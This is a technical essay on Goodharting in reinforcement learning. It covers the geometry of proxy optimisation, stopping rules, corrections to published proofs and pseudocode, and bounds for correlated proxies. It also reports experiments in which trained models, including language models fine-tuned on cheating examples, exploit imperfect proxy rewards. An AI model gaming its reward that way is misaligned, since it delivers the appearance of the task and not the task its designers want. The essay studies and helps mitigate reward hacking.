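- Between 29.2° and 77.4°, each angle has two proxy directions, one on each side of R0, and one of them leads to a fall.
- Between 77.4° and 90°, both directions lead to a fall.

If the proxy's direction is uniformly random within 90° of R0, optimising the proxy lowers the true return in 41% of cases. Small angles are safe and large ones are dangerous, but intermediate angles are poor predictors of the outcome. A statistical study should therefore find a positive but weak correlation between the angle and falls in the true return.

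### Other shapes of the curve

Optimising an imperfect proxy can affect the true return in ways other than the familiar rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The list comes from earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among a model's outputs.

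Steepest ascent can produce all four, and the first two have already appeared in the kite. With the proxy (1,1,0,0), which is 114.1° from R0, the true return falls immediately, from 0.5 to 0.333 at the boundary and then to 0.

A decline followed by improvement needs more dimensions. Suppose an agent starts in one of three equally likely states, chooses action A or B, and stops. The proxy reward for A is 3, 2 and 1 in the three states, and the reward for B is always 0. Steepest ascent from the uniform policy raises the probabilities of A in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The first probability reaches its limit of 1 when the others are at 5/6 and 2/3. The second reaches 1 when the third is at 3/4, and then the third rises to 1.

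| True reward for A in the three states | Angle | Start | First bend | Second bend | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2, 1 | 64.6° | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| −2, 2, 1 | 95.1° | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Under the second true reward, optimising the proxy ends up raising the true return, even though the angle between the two rewards is more than 90°. Under the first, the true return rises, dips and recovers completely. During the dip, the agent could still improve both returns by choosing A more often in the third state only. Steepest ascent also makes A more likely in the second state, because that earns more proxy reward, and the harm there outweighs the benefit in the third. So in larger environments the true return can begin to fall while it is still possible to improve both returns.

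### How often the true return falls

To find out how common Goodharting is, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in four kinds of environment. The gridworlds ranged from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 squares, and a run ended when the agent reached either of two opposite corners. In the cliff worlds, an agent next to the bottom row could slip into it. The random environments had 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. In the tree environments, the agent descended from the root to a leaf, and half the leaves sent it back to the root. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.99.

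The rewards depended only on the state. In most settings, each terminal state received a random reward between 0 and 1, and every other state received one between −1 and 0. Cliff squares could have rewards as low as −5, and one version of the gridworld had a random path between the corners where the reward was 0. The researchers drew two such rewards and set a random share of their entries to zero. They used the first as the true reward and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the second.

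For each proxy in this experiment, they computed a series of policies from the uniform policy to the optimal one, rather than running steepest ascent. They did this in two ways. The first uses a maximal-causal-entropy agent, whose bonus for acting randomly has weight α. The second uses a Boltzmann-rational agent, which favours better actions with strength β = 1/α. A smaller α means harder optimisation in both, and they defined optimisation pressure as e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1. They measured Goodharting by the normalised drop height, which is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure, divided by the range of true returns.

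The drop height was positive in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The two ways of applying pressure gave much the same results. The positive drop heights roughly followed an exponential distribution, so most were small and a few were large.

The 30,400 data points are not independent. The breakdown in the appendix suggests that each proxy counts twice, once for each kind of pressure, and that ten proxies share each pair of random rewards, which leaves about 1,520 separate pairs. This doesn't bias the 19.3%, but it makes the figure less precise than it would be with 30,400 independent observations.

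Drop height also differs slightly from Goodharting. Karwowski and colleagues write that it is non-zero if and only if the true return first rises and then falls with the proxy. But it is also positive when the true return falls from the start; for (1,1,0,0), it is 0.5. It is zero when the true return dips and then recovers, as in the three-state example. Karwowski and colleagues also tried four more elaborate measures and found all five highly correlated, so the choice of measure probably matters little on average.

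### What goes with a larger drop

To see which features of an environment matter, Karwowski and colleagues ran separate experiments in random environments and varied one feature at a time.

| Feature | Correlation with drop height |
|---|---|
| Projected angle between true reward and proxy | 0.29 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not significant) |

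The angle has the strongest correlation with drop height, but it accounts for only 8% of the variation. If the angles are in radians, the fitted line predicts an average drop of about 3% of the range of true returns at 90°. A weak relation is to be expected from the kite, where one proxy can lead to a large drop and another at the same angle to none. The result therefore supports the geometric account, but it also means that a designer could not predict the size of a particular drop from the angle alone.

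The other correlations are tiny. Drops were slightly smaller for short-sighted agents, which have a low discount factor, and in environments with more actions. Karwowski and colleagues call the influence of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but it explains less than half a percent of the variation. They found no effect of the number of states, and take this as a sign that Goodharting will not go away in larger environments. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from random transition probabilities to tasks with far more structure.

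They also found that the true return peaked at a higher pressure for proxies closer to the true reward (a correlation of −0.34 between distance and the position of the peak). The same is true in the two-state example if one measures pressure as they do, with Boltzmann-rational policies and proxy returns scaled to a range of 1. The peak then comes at a pressure of 0.63 for (0,1,1,0) and 0.77 for the closer proxy (0,2,1,0). But if one measures the distance travelled through Ω under steepest ascent, the peak comes sooner for the closer proxy, after 0.61 units compared with 0.75 for (0,1,1,0). Which proxy has the later peak therefore depends on how one measures the amount of optimisation.

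### Random rewards and real proxies

The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards. The *STARC* experiments mixed two random rewards, which produced proxies at a range of angles to the true reward, and the figure is the average share of cases across that range in which the true return fell. It would probably have been higher with more distant proxies and lower with closer ones.

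Most of the rewards also agree in outline, because they penalise ordinary states and reward terminal ones. An agent that learns to finish quickly will often do well under both. A real proxy can differ from the true reward in a more systematic way, for example by leaving out something the designer cares about. One commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' summary calls uniformly random reward functions "an extremely dubious assumption". Another argues that the familiar cases of Goodhart's law involve a proxy that works well in ordinary conditions and fails completely outside them. In the commenter's example, the British paid for dead snakes in India and people began to farm snakes. An angle between two reward vectors can describe such a proxy, but interpolated random rewards are a poor sample of the type. (Proxies that are accurate only near familiar behaviour need a different analysis.)

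The experiments do establish that Goodharting needs no adversary and no elaborate loophole. Two ordinary linear functions on a polytope are enough.

### Algorithms that take other paths

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent, because both move the policy in the direction of greatest gain. The two-state example lets us compare steepest ascent with the Boltzmann-rational policies from their experiments.

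| Proxy | Peak true return, steepest ascent | Peak, Boltzmann | Final true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1,0) | 0.667 | 0.563 | 0.5 |
| (0,2,1,0) | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| (0,2.9,1,0) | 0.783 | 0.781 | 0.5 |
| (0,4,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As before, the fall in true return grows as the proxy improves and vanishes once the optimum switches. But Boltzmann policies curve through the inside of the kite, and the peak is lower for the more distant proxies. For (0,2.9,1,0) the fall also comes extremely late, because the proxy hardly distinguishes MM from MS. At a pressure of 0.99, the highest in the experiments, the true return would still be 0.61, so an experiment that stops there would miss part of the drop.

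A change in how one measures distance changes the path too. Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, study a method in which a change to a rarely visited state-action pair counts as longer than the same change to a common one. In its idealised continuous form, the path at time t is the occupancy measure that maximises

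η · R − (1/t) · KL(η, η₀),

where η₀ is the starting point and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far η has moved from it. Müller and colleagues show that this path never reaches the boundary of Ω in finite time. It has no sharp bends, but a proxy can still lead it to a fall. In the two-state example, the true return peaks at 0.563 for (0,1,1,0) and at about 0.68 for (0,2,1,0), and in both cases it then declines towards 0.5. Hitting a boundary is therefore not essential to Goodharting. It is enough that the path has to curve as it approaches one.

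The guarantee that the true return rises at first when θ is below 90° depends on steepest ascent. Under other methods, the true return can fall from the start if the agent has already learned most of what the two rewards share. In the three-state example, suppose the agent chooses A 95% of the time in the first state and 50% of the time in the other two. The true rewards for A are 3, −2 and 1, and the proxy rewards are 3, 2 and 1, so θ is 64.6°. Steepest ascent on the proxy would still raise the true return at first. The method of Müller and colleagues changes each probability p at a rate proportional to p(1−p) times the proxy reward, so it moves slowly in the first state, where the rewards agree most. The loss in the second state therefore outweighs the gains in the other two, and the true return falls immediately.

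Other departures from steepest ascent favour the proxy. Under steepest ascent, no proxy can raise the true return faster at the start, per unit of distance, than the true reward can. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy's parameters, and finds cases in which optimising an inaccurate proxy leads to a high true reward sooner than optimising the true reward does. In one case, a mediocre output earns some true reward, and raising that output's probability slows progress towards the best one. A proxy that rates the mediocre output as badly as the worst ones avoids this delay.

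### Evidence from neural networks

Training neural policies departs further from steepest ascent. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' summary warns that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike gradient ascent in Ω, so the theory can't by itself explain Goodharting in those models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats geometric explanations as accounts of the mechanism and aims to quantify the loss of true return by other means.

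Rises and falls do occur in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured them with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. More recent experiments with language models show a range of outcomes:

- In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions improved on its proxy from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.
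- *ViCo* (2026) reports no such divergence in a model that writes code to reproduce charts. Its proxy and an independent score from another model rose together over 2,000 training steps, twice the usual number, apart from a dip from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) withheld the true reward from training and used it only for evaluation. Most models improved even though the proxy was imperfect. After fine-tuning on data that included examples of cheating, several learned to exploit the proxy, and some abandoned correct solutions in favour of cheating.

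The last result fits the geometric account in one respect, since fine-tuning changed the starting policy and thereby where optimisation led, while the proxy stayed the same. But the result could equally be because a model rarely discovers a trick it has never seen. The geometric account leaves this out because steepest ascent always moves in the best direction.

Language models can also optimise a proxy without training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as the number of answers grows, the true reward sometimes collapses immediately. In other cases it falls or stays flat and then rises suddenly. These curves match ones that steepest ascent can produce, but this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because four shapes cover most possible curves.

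Evidence from neural policies in control tasks is closer to the original setting. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains such policies to manage a simulated pandemic, blood glucose and traffic, and to act in a gridworld. Optimising the proxy consistently led to reward hacking, even with shorter training. The paper includes only training settings where this happened, so its results don't show how common the problem is. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) covers 15 environments and five algorithms and finds that the frequency of hacking depends on how well the reward matches the true objective. That agrees with the role of the angle, though the study relies on automatic detectors, and about a fifth of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

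These experiments track returns or count cases of hacking, but don't calculate a projected angle. They confirm that the true return can fall when a neural network is trained on a proxy, but they don't test whether the angle predicts when it will fall. Such a test would need a policy network trained by an ordinary algorithm, and either an environment small enough for exact projection or a good estimate of the angle.

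It would also need a suitable true reward. *CriticHack* (2026) trains robot policies on rewards from a vision model, and finds cases in which the task success rate rises while one specific kind of failure becomes more common. A single success score would improve steadily in these cases. If the designer objects strongly to that failure, the true reward should penalise it, and the same training run might then count as Goodharting.

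## Deciding when to stop optimising a proxy

A designer who sees only the proxy return can't tell when the true return peaks, because the proxy return keeps rising through the peak and after it. But suppose the designer knows that the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues show that this bound is enough to check whether the next change of policy could lower the true return. Their rule is to continue while

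(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in Ω) ≥ sin θ · |r₁|,

where r₁ is the projected proxy, and otherwise to keep the current policy.

Dividing the left side by |r₁| gives the step's score, which is the cosine of the angle α between the step and r₁. The agent continues while the score is at least sin θ. Under steepest ascent from the interior of Ω, the score is 1 on the first segment and falls each time the path bends.

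### The cone of possible true rewards

The candidates for the true reward are all the rewards whose projections lie within θ of r₁, and these projections form a cone around r₁. Write u₁ for r₁ rescaled to length 1. A step of length 1 at an angle α to the proxy is

d = cos α · u₁ + sin α · f,

where f is a unit vector in D perpendicular to u₁. A candidate at an angle φ ≤ θ from the proxy, also rescaled to length 1, is

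u₀ = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · e,

where e is another unit vector in D perpendicular to u₁. The step changes the candidate's return by

d · u₀ = cos α cos φ + sin α sin φ (e · f) ≥ cos(α + φ),

because e · f is at least −1. The two sides are equal when e = −f, which means that the candidate leans directly away from the step.

Suppose θ ≤ 90° and a step raises the proxy return, so that α < 90°. If α + θ ≤ 90°, then cos(α + φ) ≥ 0 for every candidate, so no candidate's return falls. If α + θ > 90°, the return falls for the candidate with φ = θ and e = −f. The step is therefore safe for the whole cone exactly when α ≤ 90° − θ, or equivalently when cos α ≥ sin θ.

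The proof uses only the two occupancy measures at the ends of the step, so the rule works with any algorithm that produces a series of policies. On a single side of Ω, α is 90° − β, where β is the angle between the proxy and the side's normal. The agent then continues as long as θ ≤ β, which applies the earlier condition that a fall requires θ > β.

### The theorem holds only up to 90°

Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for every θ from 0° to 180°. At 180°, sin θ is 0, so the agent would continue for as long as the proxy return rises. But the cone then contains every reward, including the proxy's negative, and each of those steps lowers the return under that negative. At 120° the threshold is 0.866, the same as at 60°, although the return under a true reward at 120° from the proxy would fall from the first step.

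The error is in the line of the proof that takes cosines. If some candidate loses, then α > 90° − θ, and the proof concludes that cos α < sin θ. Taking cosines reverses an inequality between angles from 0° to 180°, but 90° − θ is negative when θ is above 90°, so the conclusion doesn't follow. No optimisation step is safe with such a wide cone, so an agent that must avoid any possible loss should not start optimising the proxy.

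### Four proxies in the two-state example

In each row of the table, the agent starts from the uniform policy, the true reward is R0, and θ is the exact angle between R0 and the proxy.

| Proxy | θ | Score after the bend | Threshold sin θ | True return at the stop | True return at the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1,0) | 65.9° | 0.598 | 0.913 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| (0,2,1,0) | 41.8° | 0.218 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
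| (0,4,1,0) | 22.1° | 0.123 | 0.377 | 0.806 | 1 |
| (1,0,0,4) | 70.3° | 0.123 | 0.942 | 0.611 | 1 |

The agent always stops at the first bend. For the first two proxies, the true return peaks exactly there. For the last two, the true return would have risen to its maximum if the agent had continued.

The designer with (0,4,1,0) could not have known this. The reward (0,2,1,0) is only 19.7° from the proxy, so it could also be the true reward. If it were, continuing from the bend to MM would lower the true return from 2.19 to 2.

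Karwowski and colleagues write that continuing past the stopping point would almost surely lower the return of exactly one candidate. This holds for a path that turns gradually and has only just reached the limit. At a sharp bend, α usually jumps well past the limit. With (0,4,1,0), for example, the next segment lowers the return for about a third of the directions in the cone.

### In what sense the stopping point is the best

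If the score never rises along the path, the rule picks the last policy the agent can reach without risking a fall under any candidate. If the score can rise again, the agent may stop too soon, but every step it has taken is still safe.

The stopping point does not always have the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path, although it should according to a corollary in the paper. The worst case here is over all candidates of a fixed projected length. (The printed definition sets this length equal to θ, which seems to be a misprint for a constant.) In the earlier three-state example, where the proxy reward for action A is 3, 2 and 1, the three segments of the path score 1, 0.598 and 0.267. If θ is 18°, the threshold is 0.309, so the agent stops at the second bend. But the worst-case gain over the uniform policy is 1.3% higher at the end of the path than at the stop. Under one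 candidate, the true return does fall on the last segment, but it rose so much earlier that this candidate is still not the worst one at the end.

The theorem can also compare the current policy with the starting policy, which gives a less cautious rule. With (0,4,1,0), the direct step from the uniform policy to MM has a score of 0.692, well above 0.377, so every candidate ranks MM above the uniform policy. A designer who only wants to be sure of improving on the start can let the agent go all the way to MM. With (0,1,1,0), the direct step to MS has a score of 0.913, exactly the threshold, and the true return at MS is the same as at the start.

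### What early stopping costs

To test the rule, Karwowski and colleagues reused the environments and rewards from their study of how often the true return falls. With the rule applied, the true return never fell. The theorem guarantees this when θ is the true angle, so the result mainly confirms that the program worked. It was harder to predict how much true reward would be lost by stopping early. The table gives this loss as a share of true reward, with ranges covering the two ways of applying optimisation pressure.

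| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Gridworld with a zero-reward path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Gridworld | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |

The mean loss was about 26% across all 30,080 usable data points, with another 320 missing because of numerical instability. In random environments, the typical run lost almost nothing, but a minority lost a great deal. Some runs had negative losses, as large as 62%, meaning that stopping early left the agent with more true reward than training to the end.

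Full optimisation had lowered the true return in only 19.3% of cases, so in the rest stopping early could only lose some of that return. Even where the return did fall, the fall had to be large to justify stopping early. A line fitted to those cases puts the break-even point at a fall of about 21% of the range of true returns, though it explains only 23% of the variation. The loss from stopping early was smaller when θ was small.

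A stopping rule that guards against the worst candidate reward will do badly on average if that candidate is rarely the true reward. If the true reward is equally likely to lean away from the proxy r₁ in any direction, the candidates' components perpendicular to r₁ cancel, and their average points along r₁. The policy with the highest expected true return is then the proxy's optimum, so a designer who cares only about the average should never stop early. Stopping early makes sense only if a fall in true return is much worse than a missed gain. Karwowski and colleagues accept this and recommend the method for situations where avoiding Goodharting is essential.

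### The published pseudocode

The theorem states the inequality correctly, but the paper's pseudocode reverses it. The loop continues while R · t ≤ sin θ · |R|, where t is the current direction and R is the proxy. Both the preprint and the ICLR 2024 proceedings version contain this error. The paper's experiments presumably used the correct inequality, since no falls remained.

The loop also uses the length of R where it should use the length of r₁, which the procedure computes in its first line but never uses. Together with the backwards inequality, this mistake reverses the results in the two-state example. With (0,4,1,0), R · t is 2.17 on the first segment and the printed threshold is 1.55, so the agent never leaves the uniform policy. With (0,1,1,0), R · t is at most 0.89 and the threshold is 1.29, so the agent continues to MS and loses everything it had gained. Correcting only the inequality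 is not enough, because the agent with (0,1,1,0) would then stop at the start.

Steepest ascent requires a projection onto Ω. The flow constraints describe Ω with |S| equations and |S||A| inequalities, so finding the next direction is a convex problem of moderate size. Karwowski and colleagues consider the projection infeasible because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but solving this problem doesn't require listing the policies.

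In larger environments, the designer would have to estimate the occupancy measures from sampled runs. Independent errors in two estimates tend to increase the measured distance between them. This lowers the score, so noise will usually make the agent stop too soon, especially if the steps are small.

### Maximising the worst case over all policies

The stopping rule chooses among the policies on one path. A designer could instead search the whole of Ω for the policy with the best worst-case return. To do so, the designer has to choose a baseline, a policy whose return counts as zero under every candidate. Let b be its occupancy measure and let x = η − b. Split x into x∥, its component along r₁, and x⊥, the part perpendicular to r₁. By the same calculation as before, the worst-case gain over the baseline, for candidates of projected length 1, is

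cos θ · x∥ − sin θ · |x⊥|.

The formula fails if the angle between x and r₁ exceeds 180° − θ, but such a policy is worse than the baseline anyway. For θ below 90°, dividing by cos θ gives the objective x∥ − tan θ · |x⊥|. The objective penalises sideways movement but not movement in the proxy's direction, and the penalty rises steeply as θ approaches 90°.

This objective is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave and every local maximum on Ω is global. Karwowski and colleagues prove the equivalent result, although they call the function convex. They also give a short form of the objective in which the penalty has an extra factor of |r₁|, so multiplying the proxy by 10 would change the chosen policy.

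The baseline matters because the angle and projected length do not determine a candidate's returns. Subtracting a large constant from a candidate reward lowers every return without changing the angle or projected length, so without a baseline the worst case has no lower limit. Karwowski and colleagues calculate returns as η · r, where r is the candidate's projection. If the projection is onto D, this measures returns relative to the point of the affine hull closest to the origin. In the two-state example, that point is the occupancy measure of the uniform policy, but in other environments it may not correspond to any policy.

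The choice can change the answer completely. For the proxy (0,4,1,0) with θ = 22.1°, three baselines give three different policies:

| Baseline | True return of the best worst-case policy |
|---|---|
| SS | 0.611 |
| Uniform policy | 0.806 |
| MM | 1 |

If the baseline is MM, the agent stays there, because every move away from it would be a loss under some candidate. If the baseline is the uniform policy, the stopping rule selects the policy with the best worst case. The sensible baseline is probably the policy the designer would otherwise use, because the worst case then measures what the designer risks by switching.

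Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make that choice explicit. Their candidates are the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. The reference policy serves as the baseline because its average reward is the same under every candidate. They also warn that a broad set of candidates may make the agent too cautious. One remedy is to allow only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance between vehicles in a traffic task. This improved the worst case among rewards of that form, but the advantage shrank when the true reward contained features the designer had left out.

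### A regret bound for the first segment

For rewards of length 1, Karwowski and colleagues bound the regret of stopping at a policy πₙ, compared with the best policy, by

diameter of Ω − cos θ · (distance from the first policy to πₙ).

The first term limits how much true return the agent could gain, and the second is meant to be the amount it has already gained. The second term is correct on the first segment, because the agent moves parallel to r₁ and each unit of distance adds cos θ to the true return. After a bend, the agent no longer moves parallel to r₁ and may gain less true return per unit of distance, or even lose some.

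The bound can then fail. Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts very close to MM and optimises the proxy (0, 2.9, 1, 0), which is 30.1° from R0. It moves a distance of 1.87 along the side of the kite to MS. The kite's diameter is 2.24, so for a true reward of projected length 1, the bound on regret is 2.24 − 0.865 × 1.87 = 0.62. In the units of R0 this is 0.34, which is below the actual regret of 0.5 at MS.

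The bound holds if we replace cos θ with cos(θ + α), where α is now the angle between r₁ and the straight line from the first policy to the last. The corrected bound is rarely tight. When the agent starts from the uniform policy and stops at the first bend under (0,4,1,0), the bound is 0.92 in the units of R0, while the actual regret is 0.194.

### Refining the proxy during training

When the next step fails the test, the designer can try to learn more about the true reward instead of stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest alternating between training the agent and collecting data about the reward, so that the designer gathers just enough information to continue training safely. The designer would then need expensive information, such as expert judgement, only at the bends where the candidates disagree.

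Their appendix turns this into an algorithm. It assumes an oracle that takes the current proxy and bound and returns a better proxy with a smaller bound. It also assumes that the bounds tend to zero over repeated calls. The agent starts with a random proxy and a bound of 90°. Before each step, it calls the oracle until the step is safe. Karwowski and colleagues claim that the algorithm always finishes at the optimal policy for the true reward. They argue that the number of calls is finite because a path of steepest ascent can follow only finitely many boundary surfaces. Once the proxy is close enough to the true reward, their projections onto every such surface are less than 90° apart.

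The printed algorithm needs three repairs. Its safety test should use sin θ in place of the angle, and the score in place of the dot product of the occupancy measure and the direction of movement. The algorithm also has to recompute the direction after each oracle call, because it currently keeps the old one after the oracle has changed the proxy.

The third problem is in the claim about the final policy. The algorithm ends when no direction raises the return under the current proxy. This shows that the agent has reached the proxy's optimum, but not that it has reached the true one. Suppose that the true reward is (1,0,1,0), the current proxy is (0,0,1,0), the bound is 60° and the actual angle is 53.3°. An agent close to MM moves along the side of the kite to MS with a score of 0.958, above the threshold of 0.866. The algorithm ends there because MS is the best policy under the proxy, but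 its true return is 1.5, while SS would earn 2. To avoid this, the agent should keep calling the oracle at the proxy's optimum until that policy is optimal for every candidate in the cone, which means that the cone of candidates fits inside the policy's normal cone.

The paper does not test the algorithm experimentally, and the algorithm's main assumption is strong. People can give better feedback over time, but they rarely have a guaranteed bound on how wrong their latest reward function is.

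### Choosing the bound

The same difficulty affects the basic stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest treating the angle θ as a measure of confidence in the proxy. If an algorithm learned the proxy from data, the designer might derive a bound on θ from the algorithm's properties and the amount of data. If the designer can spend resources to evaluate the true reward, they can estimate θ directly from samples.

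An estimate that is too large because of noise is safe but wasteful. Using the 53° estimate from the Reacher test, a designer would set a threshold of 0.80 when none was needed. Poorly chosen samples, like those that made the Mirage reward look accurate, are more dangerous because they lead to a bound that is too small.

If the bound θ is too small, the guarantee disappears, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that the agent may lose as much as it would without the rule. How far θ can fall below the true angle without harm depends on the bends. With (0,1,1,0), the true angle is 65.9° and the agent stops at the peak for any θ between 36.7° and 90°, so the designer can underestimate the angle by up to 29°. If θ is below 36.7°, the agent continues to MS. With (0,2,1,0), the true angle is 41.8° and the lower limit for θ is 12.6°.

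Liu and colleagues face the same problem with their correlation bound and report that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 in a traffic simulation to 0.9 for blood glucose control, or angles of 73° and 26°. This procedure finds a bound under which the method performs well, but cannot show that the true reward satisfies it.

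The commenter who raised the dead-snakes example in response to Karwowski and colleagues' summary also objects to assuming any bound on the angle. The theorem covers a proxy like the one in that example, since θ depends on every state-action pair, but the proxy's angle from the true reward may be large. In practice, a designer whose evidence comes only from familiar conditions will probably choose a θ that is too small.

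Another option is to monitor something other than the proxy and stop when it gets worse. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward-hacking detector to choose when to stop training a language model, Llama2-7B. With a standard reward model, early stopping substantially improved the language model's results, as judged by GPT-4. It also worked better than the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training based on scores from separate evaluation tasks. In simulated workloads with both healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were reward hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Nobody has yet validated it on real training runs.

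These methods don't need an angle or an occupancy measure, which makes them much easier to use with large models. They also respond to evidence about the current run, so they don't have to stop at a bend that turns out to be harmless. But they offer no guarantee, and they can detect a fall only if the detector or the evaluation tasks reflect what the designer wants.

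## Using a proxy that is accurate only near a known policy

The angle-based stopping rule needs a bound that covers every state-action pair, including ones nobody has tried. Designers often know less. They may only have seen that the proxy tracks what they want under an existing policy, such as ordinary human driving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose proxies this way. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally.

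### Correlation on a reference policy's visits

Let w(s,a) be the share of the reference policy's discounted visits that falls on each pair, which is its occupancy measure times 1−γ. Standardise each reward by subtracting its mean under w and dividing by its standard deviation under w. Call the results Z₀ for the true reward and Z₁ for the proxy. The correlation is

c = Σₛₐ w(s,a) Z₀(s,a) Z₁(s,a),

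and Laidlaw and colleagues require it to be positive in their definition of a hackable proxy, one whose optimum earns less true return than the reference policy.

Like the cosine of the projected angle, c is a normalised dot product, but it weights each pair by its share of the reference policy's visits, so a pair the policy rarely visits hardly affects c. Suppose that in each state of the two-state example, the reference policy stays with a small probability and otherwise moves. The true reward is R0 = (0,1,0,0) and the proxy is (2,1,0,0), which is wrong only about staying in state 1.

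| Chance of staying | Share of visits on 1S | Correlation | True return of reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The projected angle is 138.2° in every row, and the proxy's optimum is always SM, which has a true return of 0, even though the proxy looks more reliable when the reference policy is better.

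The correlation can also understate a proxy's quality, because standardising removes constants but not potential shaping. Shaping R0 with Φ = (0, −2) gives (0,0,1,2), which ranks all policies as R0 does. Under the uniform policy its correlation with R0 is −0.52, so a perfect proxy would fail the definition. A designer can shape the proxy before calculating the correlation, but needs some knowledge of the true reward to see which potential would help.

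### Low error on the data, high regret

The same problem affects rewards learned from data. A reward model usually has a low mean squared error on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if this error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the model's correlation with the true reward is at least 1−ε. The bound can be tightened to √(1−ε), because a vector at angle θ to a unit vector can't come closer to it than sin θ. With a 1% chance of staying, the proxy (2,1,0,0) has a mean squared error of 0.02, or 8% of the variance, so the two bounds are 0.92 and 0.959, and the actual correlation is 0.961.

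To see how much regret a given error allows, let p be the shares of visits of some other policy and E the mean squared error under w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy misjudges that policy's average reward per visit by at most

√E · √( Σₛₐ p(s,a)² / w(s,a) ).

The second factor is at most 1/√(smallest w), so if the data cover every pair, the regret goes to zero as the error does. But a fixed error, however small, guarantees nothing about the regret if some pair is rare enough, because all of the error can be on that pair. With a 1% chance of staying, the error must be below about 0.0022 to rule out a proxy that ranks SM equal to MM. With a 0.1% chance, it must be ten times smaller. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, the second factor can reach 11 even if the data cover all 128 pairs evenly.

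Testing on fresh data from the reference policy doesn't solve this. If the designer checks the proxy on 100 independent visits, there is a 61% chance that none is to 1S. In that case, the two rewards agree on the whole sample, and the estimated correlation is exactly 1.

### A bound on the true return

Laidlaw and colleagues limit the damage by limiting how far the new policy's visits can depart from the reference policy's. They measure the departure by the chi-squared divergence

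χ² = Σₛₐ (p(s,a) − w(s,a))² / w(s,a),

which grows quickly when the new policy often visits pairs that the reference policy rarely visits. Their theorem says that

p · Z₀ ≥ (1/c) [ p · Z₁ − √(1−c²) · √χ² ].

The left side is the improvement in true return over the reference policy, measured per visit and in standard deviations of the true reward. The first term in the brackets is the same quantity for the proxy.

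The proof is short. Let X = Z₁ − cZ₀, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under w, X has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2c² + c² = 1−c². Therefore

p · X = Σ (p − w) X = Σ [ √w X ] · [ (p − w)/√w ] ≤ √(1−c²) · √χ²,

again by Cauchy–Schwarz, and rearranging gives the theorem. It holds only for policies that never visit a pair the reference policy doesn't visit. Otherwise χ² is infinite.

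The true reward is unknown, so the agent maximises the right side instead. This is equivalent to maximising the proxy return per visit minus λ√χ². Here λ = σ₁√(1−c²), and σ₁ is the proxy's standard deviation under w. The penalty is smaller when the correlation is stronger.

The optimal policy for the proxy (0,2,1,0) is MS, which has a true return of only 0.5. The reference policy is uniform and also earns 0.5. The correlation is 0.87. With the recommended penalty, the best policy has a true return of 0.73, a gain of 0.23 over the reference policy. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.15.

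With the proxy (2,1,0,0) and a reference policy that stays 1% of the time, the penalty outweighs the proxy gain in every direction, so the agent keeps the reference policy and its true return of 0.99. This prevents a disaster but achieves no improvement, and that lack of improvement is hard to rule out in general. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy would raise both the proxy and true returns but the bound never rises above zero. They rely on experiments to show that improvement is often possible. The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy, so it ensures a near-optimal result only if the reference policy was already near-optimal.

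### Penalising visits instead of action probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on a reward learned from people's preferences. Developers who use it usually penalise changes in the policy's action probabilities, which are much easier to compute than visit counts. But over a long run, a tiny change in action probabilities can greatly affect where the agent spends its time.

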